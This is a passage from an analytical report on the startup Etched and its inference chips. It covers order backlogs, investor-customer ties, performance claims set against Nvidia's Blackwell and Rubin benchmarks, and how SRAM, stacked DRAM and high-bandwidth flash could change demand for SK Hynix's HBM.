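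At the end of September, Cerebras had a backlog of $26.1 billion, mostly from OpenAI on take-or-pay terms, the strictest kind of contract. As a listed company, it has to report this number under accounting rules. Its shares still fell, partly because the value of these contracts depends on whether customers can pay.

Etched has not published the terms of its contracts, the deposits, the delivery dates or the names of most buyers. Pulse 2.0's *Etched Raises $700 Million At $21 Billion Valuation* describes the buyers only as AI companies and cloud providers. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported earlier reservations for Sohu, and it is unclear what became of them after the design changed.

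Buyers also have good reasons to sign before they know whether a chip will work. Anthropic's contract with Fractile is worth about $250 million, although Fractile has not delivered any chips. If a buyer can refuse chips that fail its tests, it risks little by signing and secures a place in the queue if the chip turns out well. Such an order shows that a serious customer thinks the chip is worth trying, but it is weak evidence that the chip will beat a GPU.

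Etched's orders are also small next to its plans. Analysts cited by AI Central estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs more than $7 million and draws about 200 kilowatts. If an Etched rack were similar, $1 billion would buy about 140 of them, which together would draw less than 30 megawatts, or 3% of a gigawatt. In August Kleiner Perkins still put total orders at more than $1 billion, although Etched's valuation had risen from $5 billion to $21 billion since December. Etched may have signed orders it hasn't announced, but there is no public evidence that orders have grown as fast as its valuation.

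#### Jane Street as investor and customer

Jane Street, Etched's first customer, was already an investor. It had put more than $100 million into Etched by June, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026). The law firm Sidley (2026) confirms that it advised Jane Street on several investments in Etched, including the July round. TNW argues that a customer who became an investor would have been a much better advertisement.

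A sale to a shareholder is weaker evidence that Etched's racks are good value than a sale to a stranger, because a shareholder also benefits when the company does well. Suppose an investor paid $100 million for Etched shares at the December valuation. By August the shares would have been worth nearly $400 million on paper, and the gain would pay for more than 40 racks at $7 million each. Such an investor might well buy a rack to help the company even if a GPU rack were slightly better value. There is no evidence that Jane Street did this, and Nvidia also finances some of its own customers.

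Etched's valuations come from sales of about 3% of the company at a time to the most enthusiastic investors. They also reflect how much Etched could be worth if it succeeds, so an investor could accept a $21 billion valuation while thinking the company would probably fail. Ignoring the time investors would have to wait, $21 billion is a fair price for a 10% chance of a company worth $210 billion and a 90% chance of nothing.

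An investment by Nvidia would have been more striking, but Nvidia almost certainly did not take part in the July round. SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026) describes the round as backed by Nvidia, though neither Etched nor Reuters names Nvidia among the investors.

Etched responds to these doubts by saying that people tried the hardware before they paid. Wachen said that every investor in the July round had tested it, as had Andrej Karpathy of Anthropic, Noam Brown of OpenAI and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Infobae's *Etched evalúa ofertas que la valúan hasta en 50.000 millones de dólares* (2026). Jane Street also tested the chip before leading the August round. In a statement published by Etched, Jane Street said it was "pleased with the early results" and praised the system's precision. If "precision" means numerical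 accuracy, this is useful evidence, because errors are one of the main risks of running a chip at low voltage.

These tests make it very unlikely that Etched is selling something that doesn't work. Jane Street depends on fast, accurate computing, has engineers who can evaluate the hardware, and invested again at twice July's valuation. However, the tests were private, and Karpathy is also an investor. Neither Wachen's account nor Jane Street's statement includes a speed, a cost per token or a comparison with a GPU. It is unclear whether the customers behind the $1 billion in contracts had tested the hardware before they signed. A large repeat order would be much better evidence than anything Etched has announced so far, if it came from a company that owns no Etched shares and had been running the racks for months.

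## Does Etched's hardware outperform Nvidia's?

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Etched's hardware outperforms Nvidia's, because Etched has not published how many tokens per second its current chip produces on any named model, and no independent tester has released results for it. New results for Nvidia's systems come out every few weeks, so outsiders do know what performance Etched has to beat.

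### What Etched and its investors have claimed

The table lists the main public claims in date order. The 2024 claims concern the old Sohu design. The May 2026 claim comes from Etched's *Rack Integration Engineer* job advertisement, which was online that month. The August claim is a company figure reported in IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Is Losing Top Talent to $21B AI Chip Startup*.

| Date | Claim | Compared with | Source |
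|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Over 500,000 tokens a second on Llama 70B | Leading AI chips, without figures | Converge Digest |
| June 2024 | One server replaces 160 GPUs | Nvidia H100 | SiliconANGLE |
| June 2024 | About ten times faster and cheaper | Nvidia GB200, then unreleased | SiliconANGLE |
| May 2026 | Over ten times the performance | Nvidia B200 | Etched |
| June 2026 | Over 80% of peak arithmetic on trillion-parameter MoE models | Other AI chips, often under 50% | Etched |
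| June 2026 | State-of-the-art throughput, latency and power efficiency in early customer tests | Not stated | Etched |
| July 2026 | "Pareto dominant" on the standard throughput-interactivity curves | Not stated | Sequoia Capital |
| July 2026 | Several times more usable computing for the same power | A typical AI chip | Raghuram and Wang |
| August 2026 | 700 nanoseconds for certain communication steps | 4,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell generation | IBTimes UK |

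The Sohu figures are now only of historical interest. The job advertisement still calls the system "purpose-built for transformers", so the tenfold lead it claims over the B200 probably dates from the Sohu period too.

The 80% figure is more specific, but it measures how busy the arithmetic units are, and a busy chip can still be slow. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has a peak of 33,300 trillion 4-bit operations a second. If heat limited it to half of that, about 16,700 trillion, an Etched chip running at 80% would need a peak of at least 20,800 trillion to match it. Etched has not disclosed its chip's peak. The 80% figure also can't apply to decode for a few users, so it must come from prefill or very large batches. It is therefore evidence that the chip can handle heat under load, but not that users get answers quickly.

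The communication figure matters more for decode. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on 64 chips, reading the weights took 0.27 milliseconds and the chips exchanged results 160 times per token. If each exchange took 4,000 nanoseconds, a user would get about 1,100 tokens a second. At 700 nanoseconds it would be about 2,600. (SiliconANGLE gives both delays in milliseconds, which would mean nearly two minutes per token.)

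Blackwell is easy to beat on this measure, however. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the links between Blackwell GPUs have several times the delay of those in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Rubin shortens this delay.

Sequoia made the boldest claim, that Etched's system is "Pareto dominant", meaning that it delivers more throughput than anything else on the chart at every level of interactivity. But Sequoia did not name the model or the competing systems, or say whether it measured throughput per chip, per watt or per dollar. The unit matters because a chip with higher throughput than a GPU could still deliver less per dollar if it cost three times as much.

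Etched (2026) promised "best-in-class throughput and latency" in its June press release, and more performance data over the summer on its website. The day after the press release, eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) pointed out that Etched had released no third-party benchmark results. Etched gave no speeds in its August announcement, and none had appeared by early December.

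### The first rack

Etched shipped its first rack to Jane Street in July 2026 and announced the delivery on 18 August. It has built a two-megawatt cluster at its San Jose headquarters, where prospective customers can test the chips.

Accounts differ on what Jane Street does with the rack. Hamid, whose firm had just invested, wrote that it was "already running production workloads". Etched wrote that Jane Street was "actively deploying the technology into its workloads", which could describe work still in preparation. Jane Street confirmed that the rack was running in its data center, but referred to the precision it "will need" for its most demanding work. The rack was probably doing useful work by mid-August, but not yet the most demanding jobs.

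Nobody has named the models running on the rack. Jane Street, a trading firm, may well run its own models, which could be much smaller than a leading chatbot and have to respond very quickly. If so, good results there would be only weak evidence of how well the hardware would serve a trillion-parameter model to thousands of people.

### How InferenceX works

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open-source benchmark, measures throughput at different levels of interactivity for each combination of model, chip and software. Its older tests use fixed-length prompts and answers, typically 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The models have included OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and several large Chinese MoE models, among them DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

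In 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test that replays recorded sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the median input as 140,000 tokens. Up to 99% of the input typically repeats earlier text, so a system with enough memory can reuse its KV cache instead of processing that text again. AgentX therefore tests memory capacity and cache management as well as raw speed.

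SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* explains that chipmakers often submit software that is built for a benchmark and that ordinary customers never use. SemiAnalysis instead tests hardware available to the AI community, repeats the tests as software changes, and publishes its code so that others can check the results. *About InferenceX* says that SemiAnalysis also fixes how sessions are replayed for AgentX, so a vendor cannot choose an easier workload.

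The vendors still have some influence over the results. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) thank Nvidia and AMD for access to machines and for engineers who helped tune them. A startup with fewer engineers to spare might get worse results from equally good hardware.

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark does not include Etched. In late August, SemiAnalysis listed nine Nvidia and AMD systems it was testing, using more than 1,000 chips, and said it would add Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and AMD's MI455X next.

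### Nvidia's latest results

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks each contain 72 Blackwell GPUs, and Vera Rubin is the next generation. Ibarra and colleagues compared all three on DeepSeek R1 in July, using Rubin measurements from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. CoreWeave had tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified its data. The table gives Rubin's output per megawatt as a multiple of the older racks'.

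| Tokens per second, each user | Multiple of GB300 with July 2026 software | Multiple of GB200 with 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | about 2 | under 3 |
| 150 | – | about 10 |
| 200 | about 4 | about 6 |
| 300 | 5.4 | GB200 cannot run this fast |

Rubin's cost advantage is smaller because the hardware is more expensive. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running one GPU costs $3.57 an hour for Rubin, $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. With July 2026 software on both, Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about a third as much at 200.

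In September SemiAnalysis published AgentX results for Rubin. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that a gigawatt of Rubin racks would earn 39% more revenue than the best GB300 setup, and that at 170 tokens a second per user, Rubin delivered up to 67 times GB300's throughput for the same cost. Both numbers can be right, because an older rack's throughput may be close to zero at high speeds, which makes the ratio huge. An operator who owned GB300 racks would run them at a more suitable speed, where the gap would be much smaller.

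Nvidia's own headline figures fall between these numbers. In August, Nvidia previewed AgentX results with up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than ten times per watt over the previous generation in the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark. If one new generation of GPUs can be 1.4, 10, 30 or 67 times better than the last, a statement that Etched leads "the curve" means little unless the curve is shown.

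### How much software changes the result

The age of the software matters almost as much as the choice of chip. Ibarra and colleagues found that at 200 tokens a second per user, a token from Rubin cost a fifth as much as one from a GB200 with 2025 software, but a third as much as one from a GB200 with current software. About a year of software work cut the cost of a token on the same GB200 rack by roughly 40%. Patel and colleagues report that throughput on Nvidia's B200 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026.

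Results for new models can improve much faster, because the first software for them is so poor. Those for DeepSeek V4 improved 100-fold in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis.

TileRT, a recent program, aims to reduce the same delays as Etched's Cluster Scale Memory. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight B200s has enough memory bandwidth to give a single user of the MoE model GLM-5 about 3,000 tokens a second, but that GPUs fall far short of this in practice because they launch thousands of kernels one after another. TileRT instead runs all of decode as one program that stays on the GPU.

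With TileRT, the eight-GPU server gave one user 340 tokens a second. The previous best was 181, on a 72-GPU GB300 rack. Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT in commercial services. But TileRT supports few models, and in August it could serve only one request at a time on each server.

Any lead that Etched measured in June or July may therefore have shrunk by now. Etched's software should also improve quickly, as software for new chips usually does. But Rubin has an advantage because it can run programs already written for Blackwell, while Etched has to write nearly everything from scratch.

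### Other custom chips in the same benchmark

SambaNova, which also makes inference chips, shows that a challenger can get its hardware measured. Its *SemiAnalysis Benchmarks SambaRack SN50 with Fast Inference on MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives two results for a rack of 16 SN50 chips. With all 16 chips working on the same stream of text, a user got about 800 tokens a second. With the rack split into two groups of eight, each user got about 400, and throughput approached the best that Nvidia's B200s achieve on MiniMax M2.7.

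The SN50 test covered only decode. In SambaNova's demonstration, Nvidia H200s handled prefill, and a customer would have to pay for those as well. The results were also not yet part of the official InferenceX when SambaNova published them. Even so, this chart gives buyers more information about the SN50 than Etched has published about its own chip.

OpenAI went further with Jalapeño, its first custom inference chip. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company ran InferenceX itself and published the model, number format, prompt length and power rating for each comparison. These are the results for DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit weights:

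| | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest throughput, tokens per second per kilowatt | 19,641 | 11,781 |
| Fastest speed for one user, tokens per second | 700 | 169 |

OpenAI's test of Jalapeño is the best public evidence that a chip designed for inference can beat a Blackwell GPU at both ends of the curve. But OpenAI was testing its own chip, counted only the rated power of the processors, and left out speculative decoding, which speeds up GPUs considerably. It also compared Jalapeño with GB300, and Rubin has about twice GB300's throughput per megawatt at low speeds. The Rubin figure comes from a separate test that measured power and tokens differently, but Jalapeño's 1.7-fold throughput lead could easily disappear against Rubin.

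Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report that Google's TPU delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. SemiAnalysis ran the test on the model Qwen 3.5, with all the chips using 8-bit numbers.

These results make Etched's claims more believable, because other custom chips have done something similar. But Etched has not published its own figures, which is mild evidence that its lead is small or limited to certain workloads. A startup with a large lead has good reason to publish, and SambaNova and OpenAI both did so before their chips were in wide use. Etched may instead be waiting for better software, or it may have more orders than it can fill and no need to attract other customers.

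### Winning at one speed and losing at another

The result of a hardware comparison can depend on the speed a customer wants, as two Nvidia systems from the same generation show. Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 on the 72-GPU GB200 rack and on servers with eight B200s. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens a second per user, the rack's GPUs had almost no advantage.

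The reason is batch size. At 60 tokens a second, the batches are large, and spreading the experts of an MoE model over 72 closely linked GPUs makes good use of every GPU. At 130 tokens a second, the batches are so small that eight GPUs can handle the work, and most of the rack's expensive links don't improve performance.

Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU in the rack costs 20% more per hour and produces 2.9 times as many tokens at the lower speed. The cost of a token, relative to the smaller server, is then

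- 1.2 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.41 at 60 tokens a second
- 1.2 ÷ 1.0 = 1.2 at 130 tokens a second

The rack would cut costs by 59% for a company summarizing documents but raise them by 20% for one selling a fast coding assistant. The ranking also depends on the model. SemiAnalysis found that B200 and B300 servers beat the corresponding racks on MiniMax M3, and that AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 rack on part of the curve for Kimi K3.

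Etched could have a similar split, since it recommends Low Voltage Inference for high throughput and Cluster Scale Memory for fast answers, and one may work better than the other. A trading firm that wants speed could be satisfied with a rack that a cloud company would find too expensive per token.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would run an Etched rack and a Rubin rack on the same work and publish six things:

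- The model, which should be a current MoE with a trillion parameters or more. A small model might fit mostly in Etched's shared SRAM and make the chip look better than it is.
- The number format, together with a check on the accuracy of the answers. Fewer bits per weight mean faster reading but can make a model worse, and an accuracy check would also catch errors caused by the low voltage.
- The context length, meaning the length of the prompts and answers and how much of the KV cache the system can reuse. AgentX would be a good choice because it covers all of this.
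- Tokens per second for each user, over the whole range of speeds.
- Tokens per watt, counting the power for cooling, networking and any separate prefill machines.
- The cost per million tokens, including the price of the rack. Etched or a customer would have to disclose that price.

CoreWeave's data for DeepSeek R1 already give a rough target. At 350 tokens a second per user, a speed that neither Blackwell rack can reach, Rubin produces 70,703 output tokens a second per megawatt at a cost of $4.18 per million. An Etched system that drew 200 kilowatts in total would have to produce

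70,703 × 0.2 ≈ 14,100 tokens a second

which is enough for about 40 users at that speed. That makes 51 million tokens an hour, so to match Rubin on cost as well, the system would have to cost no more than about $213 an hour to own and run. Rubin's software has probably improved since July, so the real target is now higher.

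## Will inference chips need more high-bandwidth memory or less?

SK Hynix earns far more from HBM than it could from its Etched shares, so whether inference chips use more HBM or less matters a great deal to it. *The Inference Unbundling* (2026), an essay from the venture capital firm Wing VC, argues that moving decode to chips with SRAM will slow growth in HBM demand and weaken the pricing power of its three makers. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) likewise presents Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip with no HBM, as a sign of a fundamental shift in how inference uses memory. SK Hynix expects inference to need much more memory of several kinds.

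HBM provides both capacity and bandwidth, and the alternatives usually replace only one of them. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and reads 20.5 TB per second, so reading all of it once takes

288 GB ÷ 20,500 GB per second ≈ 14 milliseconds

which allows about 71 tokens a second for each user. If users accept slower answers, the GPU runs out of room for their KV caches before it runs out of bandwidth. Adding some faster memory would then do little to reduce the HBM it needs. If users want faster answers, the GPU can't read all its HBM for every token, so some of the capacity is wasted and faster memory could replace part of it. The exact threshold varies, partly because an MoE model with few users reads only some of its weights at each step.

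### Chips with only SRAM

Groq, a startup founded in 2016, built its chips around SRAM. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had licensed its inference technology on non-exclusive terms. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq kept its cloud service and remained independent. Groq did not announce a price. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025), the usual figure of $20 billion comes from CNBC, which cited a Groq investor. That is nearly three times Groq's previous valuation. Patel, Xie and Nishball also give $20 billion in *Nvidia* (2026), and argue that regulators would probably have blocked an outright acquisition.

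Nvidia now sells Groq's third-generation chip as the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit). Before a model runs, software schedules every calculation and every transfer between chips to the clock cycle, so the chips lose very little time coordinating with one another. Nvidia reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second for prompts of 100,000 tokens and almost the same speed for prompts of 10,000. But the test used Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill only about a quarter of a rack's 128 GB of SRAM.

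Larger models need far more chips. The current LPU can't use number formats smaller than 8 bits, according to ServeTheHome, so each parameter takes up one byte. With 500 MB of SRAM per chip, a model with a trillion parameters needs

1,000 GB ÷ 0.5 GB per chip = 2,000 chips

or nearly eight racks of 256, before storing any KV cache. A version with 4-bit numbers, due in 2027, would halve that to 1,000 chips. Two Rubin GPUs could hold the same 4-bit weights in their HBM. When Nvidia introduced the rack, More Than Moore wondered whether 128 GB was enough for anything much larger than a 70-billion-parameter coding model.

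Nvidia therefore sells the LPUs as an addition to its GPUs. NVIDIA describes three ways of dividing the work:

- The GPUs handle prefill and send the KV cache to the LPUs, which do all of decode.
- The GPUs keep the KV cache in HBM and run attention, while the LPUs run the rest of each layer. In an MoE model, the rest consists mostly of the experts. The two kinds of chip exchange intermediate results throughout each token.
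- In speculative decoding, the LPUs run the small model and the GPUs run the large one.

Splitting each layer moves most of the weights out of HBM but frees little space. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take 0.5 TB. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of HBM, according to NVIDIA, so the weights fill only 2.4% of it. The GPUs save more bandwidth than capacity, because they no longer read the experts at every step. An operator selling very fast answers could need fewer GPUs, and so less HBM, for the same output.

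The economics are worse at ordinary speeds. Patel and colleagues argue that LPUs alone are too expensive to serve large numbers of users, because the weights fill the SRAM and leave little room for KV caches. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), which covers Nvidia's August talk at the Hot Chips conference, reports that adding LPUs raised the top speed for each user by up to five times, but that total throughput became less efficient as more of the work moved to them.

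Other makers of SRAM chips also rely on partners' chips that have more memory. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has 44 GB of SRAM, so storing a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 23 wafers. Wing VC describes a system in which Amazon's Trainium chips, which have HBM, handle prefill for Cerebras. D-Matrix designed its Corsair chip, which has no HBM, for clusters that also include GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *d-Matrix Ramps Corsair AI Inference Platform into Full Production*.

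While HBM is scarce, these chips probably won't reduce the amount SK Hynix sells. Nvidia can build LPUs without using any of its HBM supply, so LPUs add to the number of chips Nvidia can sell. Wing VC itself expects training to absorb the HBM no longer used for decode. SK Hynix would first lose some pricing power. It would lose sales only once HBM was plentiful, and those losses would come mainly from customers who pay extra for speed.

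Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix is also the planned supplier of DRAM for a later LPU, the LP40, which is to have the memory bonded directly to the chip. ServeTheHome dates the LP40 to 2028. Current racks can already hold ordinary DRAM. Patel and colleagues say each tray of 16 LPUs has two helper chips with up to 256 GB apiece. A full rack can therefore hold about 8 TB of DRAM, which is 64 times its SRAM capacity, though the DRAM is much slower.

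### SRAM and HBM together

Etched's Cluster Scale Memory shares SRAM among many chips and backs it with HBM. This design sustains demand for HBM because large models and their caches still need the space. In the earlier example, the SRAM of a thousand chips could hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model but none of the caches. If each chip also had one 36 GB stack of HBM, the stacks would total 36 TB, enough to hold the caches of many users. A real chip of this kind would probably have several stacks.

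The design could still reduce the bandwidth Etched needs from each stack. If SRAM handled half the reads that would otherwise go to HBM, the chip could run at the same speed with HBM half as fast. But the caches would take up just as much space, so Etched might buy slower stacks but no fewer gigabytes. SK Hynix would then sell a similar amount of memory, possibly at a lower price.

Low Voltage Inference, by contrast, increases the need for high-bandwidth memory. A chip that does more arithmetic for the same power needs larger batches to keep its arithmetic units busy during decode, and each additional user adds a KV cache that takes up memory. If Etched doubled a chip's useful arithmetic without adding memory, much of the gain would be lost in long conversations because the chip couldn't hold enough users' KV caches.

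The main drawback of a hybrid chip for its buyer is having to pay for both SRAM and HBM, but that helps SK Hynix, which sells HBM. An Etched rack that replaced a GPU rack would still contain HBM, though perhaps not SK Hynix's. The HBM market would gain most if hybrids took sales from SRAM-only chips.

### DRAM stacked on the processor

HBM sits beside the processor, so data has to travel sideways between them. SK Hynix is developing DRAM that sits directly on top, with vertical connections that are much shorter and more numerous. Moving a bit today takes about 2 to 3 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, and SK Hynix expects stacking to reduce this to 0.2 to 0.3, 권 reports. At the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, today's method uses roughly

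20.5 trillion bytes per second × 8 bits × 2.5 picojoules ≈ 410 watts

and stacking would use about 41. The saving is around 16% of the GPU's maximum power of 2,300 watts. A designer could instead spend the same 410 watts on moving ten times as much data, which would help decode far more.

SK Hynix's figure for today is realistic. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack uses 40 watts to supply 1,638 GB per second, or about 3 picojoules per bit. But their estimate covers the whole stack, including the energy for reading the memory cells, which shorter connections don't reduce much. The total saving would therefore be less than tenfold. For a simpler version that puts the arithmetic in the base die of an HBM stack, Ma and Patterson expect power to fall by a factor of two to three, with no change in bandwidth.

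Heat is the biggest obstacle, partly because a stacked chip has less surface for cooling. According to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*, manufacturers have so far used this kind of stacking on a large scale only for cache memory, which produces little heat.

Even HBM beside a processor can get hot enough to force the system to slow down. SK Hynix has developed cooling elements that reduce the HBM package's resistance to heat flow by over 30%, but it plans to introduce them only with later products such as HBM5 (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix unveils 'iHBM' thermal architecture that cools AI memory*). In October 2026 Ahn Hyun, the company's head of development, said the prospects for stacked DRAM depend on packaging that can solve the heat problem (Kwon, 2026, *안현 SK하이닉스 사장 "3D 적층 D램·HBF로 AI 메모리 병목 해결"*).

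Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic. Etched's chip also uses low voltage, but it can still produce as much heat as a GPU. Etched claims its design avoids "today's" problems with stacked DRAM. SK Hynix therefore owns shares in a company that argues against a product SK Hynix plans to make. Both could be right, because Etched is describing present technology and SK Hynix is developing a future version.

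Capacity would also be a problem, since the DRAM has to fit above the processor. A large system would probably still need HBM or another memory for the KV caches that didn't fit. If stacked DRAM replaced much of the HBM, SK Hynix could make up for the lost sales by supplying stacked DRAM, but only if customers chose the company over its competitors. Its lead in HBM would help less if stacked DRAM depended on packaging that a rival did better.

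### High-bandwidth flash

Flash is the memory in phones and storage drives. It holds much more data per chip than DRAM, but is slower to respond and wears out as users rewrite it. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) makes up for some of the slowness by stacking flash chips as HBM stacks DRAM and reading many parts of them at once. SanDisk, which makes flash, proposed the idea in 2025, and SK Hynix later joined its development. Ma and Patterson give these rough figures for one stack of each:

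| | HBF | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB per second | 1,638 GB per second |
| Power | up to 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before data arrives | thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |

The two companies released the first HBF specification in the summer of 2026. It allows up to 512 GB per stack and three speed grades between 0.4 and 3.0 TB per second, according to StorageReview's *High Bandwidth Flash Gets Its First Open Spec*. Google and the chip startup Tenstorrent joined the group during the work. Ahn said in October that SK Hynix was aiming for ten times the capacity and about half the bandwidth of HBM from the same generation, with a final specification in January 2027. HBF's developers hope to sell it from 2027, according to Gerstl's *SK Hynix Introduces Hybrid Memory Architecture for Improved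 AI Inference*. *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on a small AI computer that would use HBF, reports that no working HBF device existed as of November.

#### SK Hynix's simulation

SK Hynix calls its own proposal H³. It connects HBF stacks to a GPU through the HBM stacks, and the GPU can use both as main memory. Data that doesn't change, such as the model's weights, goes in the flash, and everything else stays in HBM. Inference reads the weights in a predictable order, so a buffer in the HBM base die can fetch data from the flash before the GPU needs it.

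In the simulation, H³ delivered up to 2.69 times as much throughput per watt as a system with HBM alone. Blocks and Files' *SK Hynix proposes HBM and HBF hybrid for LLM inference* (2026) reports that SK Hynix simulated an Nvidia B200 with eight stacks of HBM3E and eight of HBF. In the workload, every user's question relied on the same enormous KV cache, which was computed in advance and read-only. A company might use such a cache to let employees ask questions about a huge collection of documents.

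With a cache of 10 million tokens, H³ could handle 18.8 times as many questions at once and generated 6.14 times as many tokens per second. With one million tokens, which is still a very long context, it generated only 1.25 times as many per second. SK Hynix also assumed that HBF would have about the same bandwidth as HBM, which is twice the target Ahn described in October. A system built to that target would probably gain less.

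In the 10-million-token case, two GPUs with HBF could replace up to 32 with only HBM. At 192 GB of HBM per GPU, total HBM would fall by up to 94%, from 6.1 TB to 0.4 TB. That reduction, which comes from SK Hynix's own research, is the most worrying figure for HBM sales in any of these designs.

#### Caches that change

Most conversations don't share a huge fixed cache, and Ma and Patterson consider HBF infeasible for caches that change with every token. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) found only one earlier study that showed a benefit from HBF, and that study used it as a read-only addition to HBM. The paper called HBF's value for general use unclear.

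A rough calculation suggests that wear depends heavily on the model. Take the hypothetical chip with 4,000 trillion operations a second and give it eight HBF stacks, or about 4,100 GB. Running prefill for Llama 3 70B nonstop, it could process at most about 28,600 tokens a second and would write 330 KB for each, or 9.4 GB per second. Blocks and Files gives flash's endurance as about 100,000 writes, so the stacks would last

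4,100 GB × 100,000 ÷ 9.4 GB per second ≈ 44 million seconds

or 1.4 years, well short of the four years a buyer might keep a rack. With a cache a tenth the size, they would last about 14 years at the same prefill speed. Flash has to erase data in large blocks, which would shorten both times, but models with compressed caches might make wear manageable.

*HBFlex* (2026) proposes storing everything in HBF, even KV caches that keep changing, and reports average throughput up to 3.3 times that of H³. No HBF device was available to confirm that result. If such a system worked in practice, HBF could completely replace HBM in some inference chips, whereas H³ still needs HBM.

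SK Hynix makes flash as well as DRAM, so it would be one of the companies selling high-bandwidth flash (HBF). But the published specification lets other companies build competing HBF, and HBF would have to cost much less per gigabyte than HBM to attract buyers. SK Hynix could therefore sell more gigabytes and still earn less.

### How fast the KV cache grows

Kim Ho-sik of SK Hynix estimated in September that systems of several cooperating agents could generate up to 15 times as many tokens as earlier workloads. In Kim's example, 1,000 agents produce 10.5 TB of KV caches. Storing those caches in SRAM would take 21,000 Groq chips, or 82 racks.

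Compressed caches would need only about a tenth of that, but longer contexts can cancel out the saving. The table gives the total for 1,000 agents, with and without compression, and its share of the HBM in a 72-GPU Rubin rack:

| Context per agent | 330 KB per token | 33 KB per token |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 10.5 TB (51%) | 1.0 TB (5%) |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 TB (203%) | 4.2 TB (20%) |
| 400,000 tokens | 131 TB (633%) | 13.1 TB (63%) |

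An agent with a modern compressed cache and 400,000 tokens of context would therefore need more memory than an agent in Kim's example. That context length is the low end of the range Nvidia's Ian Buck described for demanding customers.

These caches don't all have to be in HBM at once, though. An agent waiting for a program to finish isn't producing tokens, so an operator can move its cache to cheaper memory. Nvidia has software that puts caches on storage drives. SK Hynix itself proposes keeping them in a pool of DRAM that many servers can reach, so that prefill servers don't have to copy each cache to a decode server. Growing KV caches are therefore a strong reason to expect that inference will need more memory, but a weaker reason to expect that the extra memory will be HBM.

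### What this means for HBM sales

Ahn expects the total performance of AI infrastructure to grow 19-fold between 2026 and 2030, because the effects of harder tasks, longer contexts and more requests multiply. That is a little more than doubling every year, so total demand for HBM would still grow slightly even if the HBM needed for a given amount of inference halved every year. Ahn's company sells memory, so it has an interest in a high forecast. Ma and Patterson cite a market-research projection that annual sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over five to eight years. Neither figure is a forecast of HBM sales, but they give a useful range.

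The table shows HBM demand as a multiple of today's if inference grows fivefold or 19-fold. The flash row uses the 94% reduction from SK Hynix's simulated workload, and the other percentages are illustrative assumptions.

| Outcome | HBM needed for the same inference | Demand after fivefold growth | Demand after 19-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and SRAM–HBM hybrids remain the norm | 100% | 5.0 | 19 |
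| SRAM-only chips replace a quarter of the HBM | 75% | 3.8 | 14 |
| Stacked DRAM replaces half of the HBM | 50% | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Flash replaces HBM as fully as in the simulation | 6% | 0.3 | 1.2 |

HBM demand falls only in the flash row, and only if growth is slower. That row also assumes that all inference resembles a workload chosen to suit flash. HBM use per token will most likely fall while total demand rises, at least until 2028, because flash and stacked DRAM are not yet ready to replace HBM at scale.

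SK Hynix could still suffer if it builds for 19-fold growth and gets fivefold growth over eight years. Stacked DRAM would at least use the same kind of memory cells as HBM, so much of the company's DRAM capacity would remain useful. Flash needs different production lines, and a quick shift to HBF could leave new DRAM factories short of orders. Etched's hybrid design poses less of that risk to SK Hynix than designs built around SRAM or flash alone, because every chip Etched sells still needs HBM.

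## Can the investment secure memory for Etched while SK Hynix depends on Nvidia?

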